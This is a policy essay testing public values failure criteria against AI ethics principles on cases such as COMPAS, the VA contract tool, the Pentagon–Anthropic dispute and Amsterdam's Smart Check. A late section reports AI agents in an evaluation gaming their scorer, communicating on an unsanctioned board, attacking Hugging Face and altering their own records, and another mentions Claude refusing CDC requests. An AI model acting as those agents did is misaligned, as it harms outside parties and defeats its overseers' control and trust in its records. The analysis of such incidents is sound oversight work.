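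In October 2025, Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* that human page views had fallen about 8% in recent months compared with the same months of 2024. The foundation had noticed unusually heavy traffic in May and June, much of it apparently from Brazil, and found that many of the visitors were bots built to look human. The decline became visible after the foundation improved its bot detection and reclassified the traffic.

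Miller attributed the fall to generative AI and social media changing how people look for information, and especially to search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text. He warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. With fewer volunteers to edit them, the articles could deteriorate, and so could the AI systems that rely on them.

The foundation measured only the fall in visits, without separating the effect of AI from that of younger people turning to video, and human visitors are hard to count when bots imitate them. The link from visits to editors is also uncertain. An 8% fall in visits would mean 8% fewer new editors only if the lost visitors were as likely as others to start editing, and someone looking up only a film's release date probably wasn't going to edit the article. Editor numbers don't always follow readership either. The number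 of active editors on the English Wikipedia fell by more than a third between 2007 and 2013, while readership was growing. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) attributes this decline to rules and automated tools that put off newcomers.

There is better evidence of a fall in contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. Programmers may have been happy with the answers they got from ChatGPT, but these were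 private, so they did not help the next person with the same question. Wikipedia's editors may behave differently, since many write about subjects they enjoy rather than to solve someone's immediate problem.

Even a large loss of editors would meet the criterion only if nothing could adequately replace them. AI companies could hire writers or have models produce an encyclopedia. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, but it adapted many of its articles from Wikipedia, so it was not really an independent substitute. A better model could write clearer articles from existing sources, but it would be harder to replace the process in which strangers with opposing views argue over which sources to trust, in public, where anyone can read the argument.

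Money is also only a partial substitute. The Wikimedia Foundation sells large companies fast, reliable access to its articles through Wikimedia Enterprise. The fees can pay for servers and engineers, but volunteers don't write for money, and some might resent working unpaid for an AI company's supplier.

Wikipedia serves a public value most directly by giving citizens a free source of shared facts, which supports democratic governance. Search companies have treated their summaries as a replacement for visiting the site, but so far there is only a warning that this will damage the community that writes the articles, so confidence in a public values failure is low. However, the companies can no longer plausibly argue that such damage was unforeseeable. They could measure it fairly easily by comparing the number of new editors on articles that their summaries often replace with the number on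 similar articles that they rarely replace.

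## Private control of public decisions and citizens who cannot object

When a government buys software, the supplier's technical choices can decide how the state treats people. Suppose a county buys a tool that scores 1,000 defendants from 0 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. If the supplier labels everyone who scores at least 7 as high risk, the label covers 200 people, of whom 120 go on to reoffend. With a cut-off of 6, it covers 350, of whom 175 reoffend. The lower cut-off therefore identifies 55 more people who reoffend and wrongly labels 95 more who don't. A legislature could debate whether that is acceptable, but an engineer can decide it by changing the cut-off.

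Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, warn that governments can hand policy questions to private companies in this way. They want regulators to put human and public rights first, to have technical expertise as well as knowledge of their own field, and to keep policymaking public. Keeping it public requires what they call "political visibility": people can see that a technical choice raises a political question. Publishing the cut-off would not achieve this unless someone also explained what happens to the 95 people. They cite the US Census Bureau as a good example because it published sample data from different versions of a privacy technique so people could see how each version would affect them.

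Mulligan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and most of the article's examples of good practice come from that administration, so its praise for them is not independent. But the article's warning does not depend on those examples, and it fits four of Bozeman's criteria well: values articulation, imperfect public information, imperfect monopoly and scarcity of providers.

### A secret risk score in a Wisconsin court

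In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The scores came from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by a company then called Northpointe. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

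Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than him as an individual, and that they took his gender into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records used to produce his COMPAS scores, and that including gender made the predictions more accurate. The trial judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

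But the court limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains the scores must also warn that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies had raised concerns about bias against minority offenders, and that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

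The Loomis ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts and settles only the due process question. Loomis did not argue that the use of gender violated his right to equal protection. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, without approving or rejecting the ruling.

The criterion of imperfect public information fits best. The value at stake is a defendant's right to be sentenced on accurate information, which the Wisconsin court itself recognised. Loomis could correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire, but he could not find out whether the formula gave an answer too much weight. The required warning only partly solves this problem, because judges learn from it that a score may be wrong but not by how much. There is high confidence that Loomis lacked the information, but only moderate confidence that this was a public values failure, since the court added some protection and the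 scores may not have changed the sentence.

The case for imperfect monopoly is weaker. Sentencing belongs to the state, and a judge still passed the sentence. The judge's role would matter less if judges routinely followed the scores. Researchers could test whether they do by comparing defendants just below the "high risk" cut-off with those just above it. If those above it received much longer sentences than otherwise similar people below it, Northpointe's cut-off would in effect be setting punishments.

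There was no obvious scarcity of providers either, since some risk assessment tools publish their factors and weights. Wisconsin could have sought one of those or required disclosure in its contract. Values articulation is harder to judge. COMPAS was meant to help corrections staff with decisions such as treatment and supervision, and its use in sentencing raised policy questions of its own. However, Loomis was able to object before the state's highest court, which then restricted that use.

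### The tool that marked veterans' contracts "munchable"

In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to US military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts, more than 2,500 for each day of the review. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), started work at the VA on 17 March. He had no experience in health care or government, and he finished the first version of an AI tool for the review on his second day.

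The tool labelled contracts it classed as inessential "MUNCHABLE". ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and a list of more than 2,000 contracts that the tool had flagged. The code used an older OpenAI model to extract details such as a contract's value, and then to classify the contract as munchable or not. In both steps the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or roughly $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

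The instructions told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but they did not explain how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. ProPublica published some of the results.

| Contract | Model's reason for flagging it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Internet service for VA offices | Several steps removed from patient care, and VA staff could probably do the work | The VA needs internet access to function |
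| Maintenance of ceiling lifts | No evidence of direct clinical support | Staff use the lifts to move patients, and the contract calls them critical safety devices |
| Work on medical records and billing | An administrative "soft service" | The same answer described the work as essential |

Lavingia's team had revised the instructions after earlier mistakes, but ProPublica found that the revisions addressed only contracts the model had failed to flag, not those it had flagged wrongly.

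The VA defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He also said the VA would not cancel services for veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said that VA staff had corrected the wrong values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. He said he would never recommend that someone "run my code and do what it says".

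ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. This does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations, since officials might have chosen the same contracts without it.

The public value at stake is medical care for veterans, which the VA promised to protect. Staff who understood the contracts had little opportunity to defend them. Before Lavingia arrived, one employee had a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. Many employees could not see who made the final decision. As with the clinicians who check refusals under WISeR, human review protects people only if reviewers have enough time and information to disagree. Confidence that this was a failure of values articulation is moderate, because the best evidence about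 rushed objections predates the tool and the VA describes a more careful process.

The evidence for imperfect public information is stronger. Members of Congress repeatedly asked which contracts the VA had cancelled and received incomplete lists. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs eventually counted 655, dozens more than the department had disclosed, and that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. Lavingia had put the code online in late March with Musk's approval, so anyone who found it could read the instructions, but they could not tell which contracts had ended because of it. GIJN's *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files* notes that AI's role in choosing contracts went undisclosed.

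Voters had elected a president who promised to reduce spending, which was a good reason to review contracts. But the election result doesn't show that voters wanted to stop maintaining patient lifts, and the VA's own policy was to spare patient care.

Scarcity of providers is a possible later failure. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts because VA staff could supposedly do the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze and Trump officials hoped to cut about 80,000 of its jobs. Confidence is low for now because establishing this failure would require evidence that a service stopped and nobody replaced it. Imperfect monopoly does not fit at all because the state was making its own decisions, though badly. Lavingia worked for the government, and OpenAI supplied only the model.

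### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The US Defense Department was already using Anthropic's Claude models when the two disagreed over limits on their use. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

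On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never have "veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. On the last day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered defence contractors to stop doing business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate government systems.

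Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. It won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), but lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
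|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot access, alter or shut down a model that the department has deployed | It builds restrictions into its models, and some have blocked work for government users |
| The government's reason for acting | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
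| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The department may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

The wording of the statutes explains some of this disagreement, but the courts also read the facts differently. The California court discussed an incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit's majority was more concerned about what Anthropic might do later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared the company would design Claude to block national security work, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

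The department's best argument is imperfect monopoly. Few functions belong more clearly to government than waging war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials answerable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

A company that refuses in advance to sell its product for a particular purpose leaves the government free to buy another, but one that decides during an operation whether a strike may go ahead is exercising military authority. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. His account is the strongest evidence of private control, but the calls would have concerned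 exceptions to the two fixed limits, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Anthropic also could not see how the department used Claude or enforce its terms technically, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

The department did need time to switch, since Trump and Hegseth allowed six months. The D.C. Circuit also pointed to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms permitted using Claude in an overseas operation then under way, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Before the designation, Amodei had told officials that Anthropic did not object to that use. This evidence supports a diagnosis of imperfect monopoly, but only with low confidence.

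Scarcity of providers does not support the department's case, because Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers. It may support Anthropic's case if the missing good is protection from mass surveillance. Privacy had broad support in Bozeman's survey, and a rule that permits all lawful uses protects privacy only as far as the law does. But Anthropic is a poor substitute for a law, because nobody elected it and it can change its terms whenever it likes, as it did when it gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Confidence in this diagnosis is also low, because the law does not yet clearly recognise the specific protection Anthropic wanted.

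Neither side gave the public much chance to influence how the military could use AI to monitor citizens. Amodei and Michael exchanged private emails and draft contract terms from December 2025 to March 2026, and the disputed wording would have helped decide those uses. Meanwhile, Hegseth ordered in a memo of 9 January that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". The department has the better democratic claim, since it answers to an elected president and Congress writes the laws that limit it. There is moderate confidence that both sides' conduct was a failure of values articulation.

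The failure would be worse if the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, because other companies might then keep similar concerns to themselves. Anthropic has made the related argument on appeal that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The courts are divided on why the government acted, so whether it retaliated remains unsettled.

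The case for imperfect public information is also moderately strong. A four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale in the California case, and Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued. Secrecy about a military operation is easy to defend, but citizens could know the general rule on surveillance without learning which operations use it. Replacing Anthropic would not make the technology easier to understand. Judge Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

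Mulligan and Bamberger put rights first, which favours limits on surveillance. But they also want democratic deliberation to settle conflicts between values, and they warn against fixing values permanently in technology, which favours the department. By their standard, a written ban is at least better than one hidden in a model's training, because a legislator can read it and object to it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was pending in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the department can keep removing Claude from its systems. A win for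 Anthropic would establish that Hegseth exceeded his powers, but it would not settle which limits should apply to military AI.

### Where accountability and transparency find the same fault

A reviewer using an ordinary list of principles would have easily identified the problem in Loomis. The formula was secret, so a defendant could not check it, and "transparency" describes that fault at least as well as "imperfect public information".

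In the VA case, a reviewer who looked only at the software could wrongly conclude that it met the transparency principle, because Lavingia had published the code. Accountability works better because it leads the reviewer to ask who cancelled each contract and who could reverse the decision, which would uncover much the same fault as values articulation. Scarcity of providers raises the question of who will maintain the patient lifts after the contract ends, which transparency and accountability don't raise directly.

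The term "accountability" is least helpful in the Anthropic dispute, because both sides can use it. The department can say that a company with no voters to answer to was limiting elected officials, and Anthropic can say that officials were escaping scrutiny by punishing a critic. Bozeman's criteria separate these complaints. The department's complaint is about imperfect monopoly, and evidence of how much control Anthropic had over operations could settle it. Anthropic's is about values articulation and depends mostly on why the government acted. Both could be true, and the criteria do not determine which would matter more.

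## The two methods compared on the same cases

No published study appears to have applied Bozeman's criteria and a principle list to the same AI deployments and compared the results. The closest work combines the two methods. Schiff and colleagues presented their experiment as a study of public values failure, but drew the values they tested partly from AI ethics documents. Ganapati and a co-author started from public values and arrived at three more principles: security and privacy, verifiable trust, and data and algorithms that people can contest. The comparison below is therefore a first attempt, made by a single assessor who already knew how both cases ended.

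Robodebt would be a poor test because it would fail under almost any method. Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam abandoned in 2023, is a harder case because its makers tried to follow good practice. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is also hard, because AI agents did something nobody had asked them to do.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

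Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making that choice, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigations were unpleasant even for innocent applicants, since officials could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced, and payments might be delayed. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

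Trouw investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Their account, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), describes a model that scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. The model left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The city chose a type of model in which it is fairly easy to see how each characteristic changes the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

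A high score did not by itself stop anyone's benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

The city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop, arguing that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to a lack of democratic control, according to the city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam. In response, the developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

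### Bias before and after correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
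| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When groups differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

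The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. They did the opposite among the other cases. This made it harder for the model to associate errors with characteristics more common among non-Western applicants. Most of the gap by nationality disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In the city's tests, the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

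The pilot took place in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The biases had reversed.

| Stage | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more often | Men 14% more often |
| Corrected model in tests | Nearly equal | Gap not corrected |
| Corrected model in the pilot | Dutch applicants more often | Women 22% more often |

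These gaps may be partly due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 100 people in a pilot with equal numbers of men and women. A 22% gap would then mean 55 women and 45 men, which an unbiased model could easily produce. The city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive, which is reasonable if the actual numbers were similarly small.

The accounts conflict on whether the model worked. The city's summary reports fewer false positives and better performance than the old method. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed one. Neither the city nor Lighthouse Reports could rule out discrimination, and in November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. City councillors backed the decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at about €500,000,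 plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but the first figure is an estimate because city staff did most of the work.

### The diagnosis from a principle list

The principles used here are the five most common in Jobin and colleagues' count, which *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) also cites as those on which guidelines converge. They make a fair test because nobody chose them with Smart Check in mind. The table applies them at two dates because anyone judging after the pilot knows its results.

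| Principle | Just before the pilot | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Met: a public description and an explainable model | Met: the city also gave journalists the model and summary results |
| Justice and fairness | Apparently met: little difference by nationality | In doubt: gaps for women and Dutch nationals |
| Non-maleficence | Mostly met: staff checked every flag | In doubt: possibly more needless investigations |
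| Responsibility | Partly met: city staff were in charge, but elected councillors heard about the pilot very late | Mostly met: a named official stopped the pilot and explained why |
| Privacy | Disputed: formal assessments, but strong objections from recipients | Disputed: the same use of data with less benefit to justify it |

A reviewer using this list in early 2023 would probably have let the pilot go ahead, perhaps after asking for a debate in the city council. By the end of the year, the same reviewer would have had good reason to stop it.

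The list contributed to that change. Amsterdam looked for bias because it took fairness seriously, and found it twice. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias. This contrast is strong evidence that a principle can affect what an organisation does, at least when staff turn the principle into a measurement.

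The city could not tell from the principle of "fairness" which of the four measures to use, or how large a gap to accept. Relying on that principle also led the city to judge the model without deciding what to do about the caseworkers. When the pilot ended, Amsterdam returned to a process that its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant quoted by Pulitzer Center, asked why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people. One answer is that a model can repeat the same mistake across a whole city, but a list of principles written only for AI makes it easy to forget to compare the model with people.

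### The diagnosis from the failure criteria

Two public values are at stake, and both come from the Dutch constitution. Article 1 requires equal treatment, and Article 20 gives people who cannot support themselves a right to state assistance.

The evidence fits values articulation best. Recipients' representatives had opposed the model for a year before the pilot. Councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. But the recipients' objections changed the model, and elected politicians eventually ended the project. Confidence in this diagnosis is therefore moderate for the decision to start the pilot and low for the project as a whole.

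The city seems to have recognised such a gap. In its October 2023 reply to the local audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), the executive agreed that it should approve high-risk algorithms itself and discuss with the council how to deal with bias. The reply does not mention Smart Check. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024, so recipients lost one way of objecting while the city was improving another.

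A flag could delay a payment and so threaten subsistence, but there is no published evidence that anyone in the pilot went without food or rent as a result. Applying the subsistence criterion still leads the reviewer to examine what happens after an investigation. A city spokesperson said that national welfare rules oblige municipalities to punish people, and correcting the training data would not change those rules.

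Most of the other criteria fit badly. City staff built the model, so no private company was exercising the state's powers, and nobody earned a fee for each flag. The city also stopped within months, so the criterion of a short time horizon does not fit either.

A reviewer who starts with the goods people lack might still usefully question the project's purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. That project would have served Article 20 more directly. De Zwart thought of this without Bozeman's criteria, but a reviewer checking Smart Check for fairness and transparency could easily miss it.

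On the strict definition, Smart Check was probably not a public values failure, because a public authority stopped it before any serious harm came to light. That is a sensible judgment of Amsterdam's institutions, but it is little help to an official who has to decide whether to extend the pilot and needs to know whether the model discriminates.

### Scores for Smart Check

| Test | Principle list | Failure criteria |
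|---|---|---|
| Catches real failures | Partial: detected possible discrimination, but only with pilot data | Partial: detected weak consultation early, but not bias |
| Clears sound deployments | Untested, with a risk of false alarms if any gap counts as unfair | Untested |
| Different assessors agree | Poor | Untested |
| Locates the cause | Partial: showed which groups the model treated worse, but not why | Poor: identified problems around the model only |
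| Points to a remedy | Partial: retrain the model, then stop using it | Partial: let elected councillors decide earlier, and reconsider the penalties |

The "poor" rating for agreement is based on what happened in Amsterdam. Deloitte and the data commission approved a project that the Participation Council rejected as a violation of rights. After the pilot, its manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another twelve months to improve the model, but Groot Wassink stopped the project. These parties had different interests and did not all see the same evidence, so their disagreement is weaker evidence than a test with two independent assessors would provide. Still, it is the kind of disagreement Mittelstadt expects behind a shared principle. The criteria might not have produced more agreement, since reasonable people could also disagree about whether three meetings with recipients were enough.

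Neither method explains why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population, so the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. The city could have raised it. The reversal was less straightforward and was the main reason for stopping.

Discrimination had no easy remedy either. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an April 2026 interview in Cursor, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that people can really only establish discrimination after it has occurred, and that preventing it means dealing with its deeper causes. She suggests it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. For a welfare office, that could mean simpler forms and fewer changes for recipients to report.

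The list works slightly better here, mainly because the decisive question was about the model's outputs. Applying the criteria would have led to their main objection before the first bias test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted more than a day. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

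Unintentional faults in the evaluation gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and the agents took part even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also altered parts of their own records. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI has described separately.

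The public value at stake is public safety. But ordinary market failure explains much of the case, because OpenAI gained from the evaluation while Hugging Face, which had no part in it, suffered the attack. The standard remedy would be to make developers pay for such damage.

Bozeman's criteria also apply to the inquiry that followed. OpenAI invited the investigators, who worked there for six days in total. The company set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

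A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. This case fits the criterion of scarcity of providers fairly well, because the public may need an independent account of a serious accident but nobody has a secure right to produce one. Confidence in the diagnosis is low, since it is unclear whether society has agreed that AI incidents require such a body. The criterion of imperfect public information fits only moderately well, because the investigators published a detailed report less than seven weeks after the attack.

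All of this would be just as true if the agents had attacked Hugging Face for money or by accident. The criteria apply to the institutions around the agents and do almost nothing to explain why hundreds of agents took part. An independent accident board would have produced a better report on the attack, but its existence alone would not have made the agents behave differently.

### What neither method explains

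The five common principles describe the break-in more directly. It breached non-maleficence and raised obvious questions about responsibility. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) separates broad ethical values like these from applied principles such as security and human control. The applied principles are more useful here. Before the evaluation began, a reviewer concerned with human control could have asked whether the agents could contact each other and who would notice if they did. None of Bozeman's criteria leads as directly to those questions.

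But "loss of human control" describes what happened without explaining it. An explanation would also have to account for differences between the agents. The report describes one agent that decided not to participate because it considered the attack malicious. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on the investigators' data, at least twenty agents asked themselves whether to take part in the attack or other cheating, and three considered warning humans. METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn them.

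METR has proposed questions for finding the root cause of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would reliably remove the cause. Neither a principle list nor the failure criteria include these questions.

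Answering these questions requires experiments on the models. Suppose investigators give 1,000 copies of a model solvable tasks and another 1,000 impossible ones, in a properly sealed environment. If 5 copies in the first group and 200 in the second try to break out, impossible tasks are a major trigger. The investigators could then repeat the experiment with versions saved at different stages of training. A jump from 20 attempts to 200 after one stage would suggest that something in that stage reinforced the behaviour.

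The result would affect which remedy to choose. If OpenAI only removed impossible tasks from its evaluations, the agents might behave well there and still cause trouble at work, where people often ask for things that can't be done. Retraining might reduce the tendency, while stronger isolation would only limit the damage.

A principle list works well for detecting the Hugging Face failure but poorly for locating its cause. Bozeman's criteria are partly successful at detecting the failure and just as poor at locating its cause. The principle list suggests better containment as a remedy, while Bozeman's criteria suggest better public oversight. The case provides no evidence on the other two of the five tests, which concern sound deployments and agreement between assessors.

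In a personal piece for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. If that is right, both methods have a serious limit, because neither covers the hardest part of the diagnosis.

### Using the methods in sequence

Reviewers can use the methods to answer different questions at different stages. They can apply Bozeman's criteria before anyone has built a model, using the law, the contract and the plan for consultation, but they need a working system to test for bias or loss of control. It would therefore make sense to apply the criteria first, then use a list of principles with a specific measurement for each, and carry out a technical investigation if the system behaves in a way that nobody can explain.

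In Amsterdam, this order would have brought the recipients' objections and the question of penalties before the city council in 2021 or early 2022. Councillors might have preferred to spend the money on more personal contact with welfare recipients, an alternative IJmker recalls discussing with a colleague. If they had approved the project, the bias tests would have followed much as they did.

The city discovered the bias in its caseworkers' decisions only because it was collecting data for Smart Check. Stopping after a paper review in 2021 could have saved part of the €535,000, but it could also have left that bias unnoticed. This is a reason to allow small tests without consequences for applicants, such as the one in 2022, even when the early review is unfavourable, and to run the same bias test on the caseworkers whether or not the city builds a model.

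For a system like the Hugging Face agents, the early reviewers would ask who bears the damage if the agents escape and who has the right to investigate. Testers would later check the isolation and look for attempts to get around it. Two cases are not enough to show that this sequence works better than either method alone, especially since both outcomes were already known. A fairer trial would give separate teams the documents for the same new deployments, with one team using the list, one the criteria and one the sequence, and compare their verdicts with what happened a few years later.

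## Are public values too vague to diagnose anything?

Separate teams could test Bozeman's criteria fairly only if the criteria meant much the same to each team. Critics have long doubted that ideas like these have a shared meaning. In *The Limits to Public Value* (2007), Rhodes and Wanna complained that public value is "all things to all people". The same complaint could be made about public values, and it can mean four different things.

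| Complaint | Everyday example | Example in a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: a term has several meanings | "Bank" | "Public value" may mean a manager's achievement or a right that citizens share |
| Over-breadth: a term covers almost everything | A horoscope that fits every reader | Any bad outcome counts as a public values failure |
| Contestability: people disagree about the value itself | Whether inherited wealth is fair | Whether claimants owe the state access to their bank records |
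| Vagueness: a term has no sharp threshold | How many grains make a heap | How many people must go without before someone is "hoarding" a benefit |

These faults need different remedies. A definition can remove ambiguity but may leave a term just as vague, and a numerical threshold won't persuade people who reject the value it measures.

### What Rhodes and Wanna were criticising

Rhodes and Wanna were writing about Moore's idea of public value, in the singular. They doubted that it suited Westminster systems, parliamentary governments in which ministers direct officials and disciplined parties support the ministers. They feared that managers who tried to create public value would become "Platonic guardians", deciding what is good for the public in place of elected politicians.

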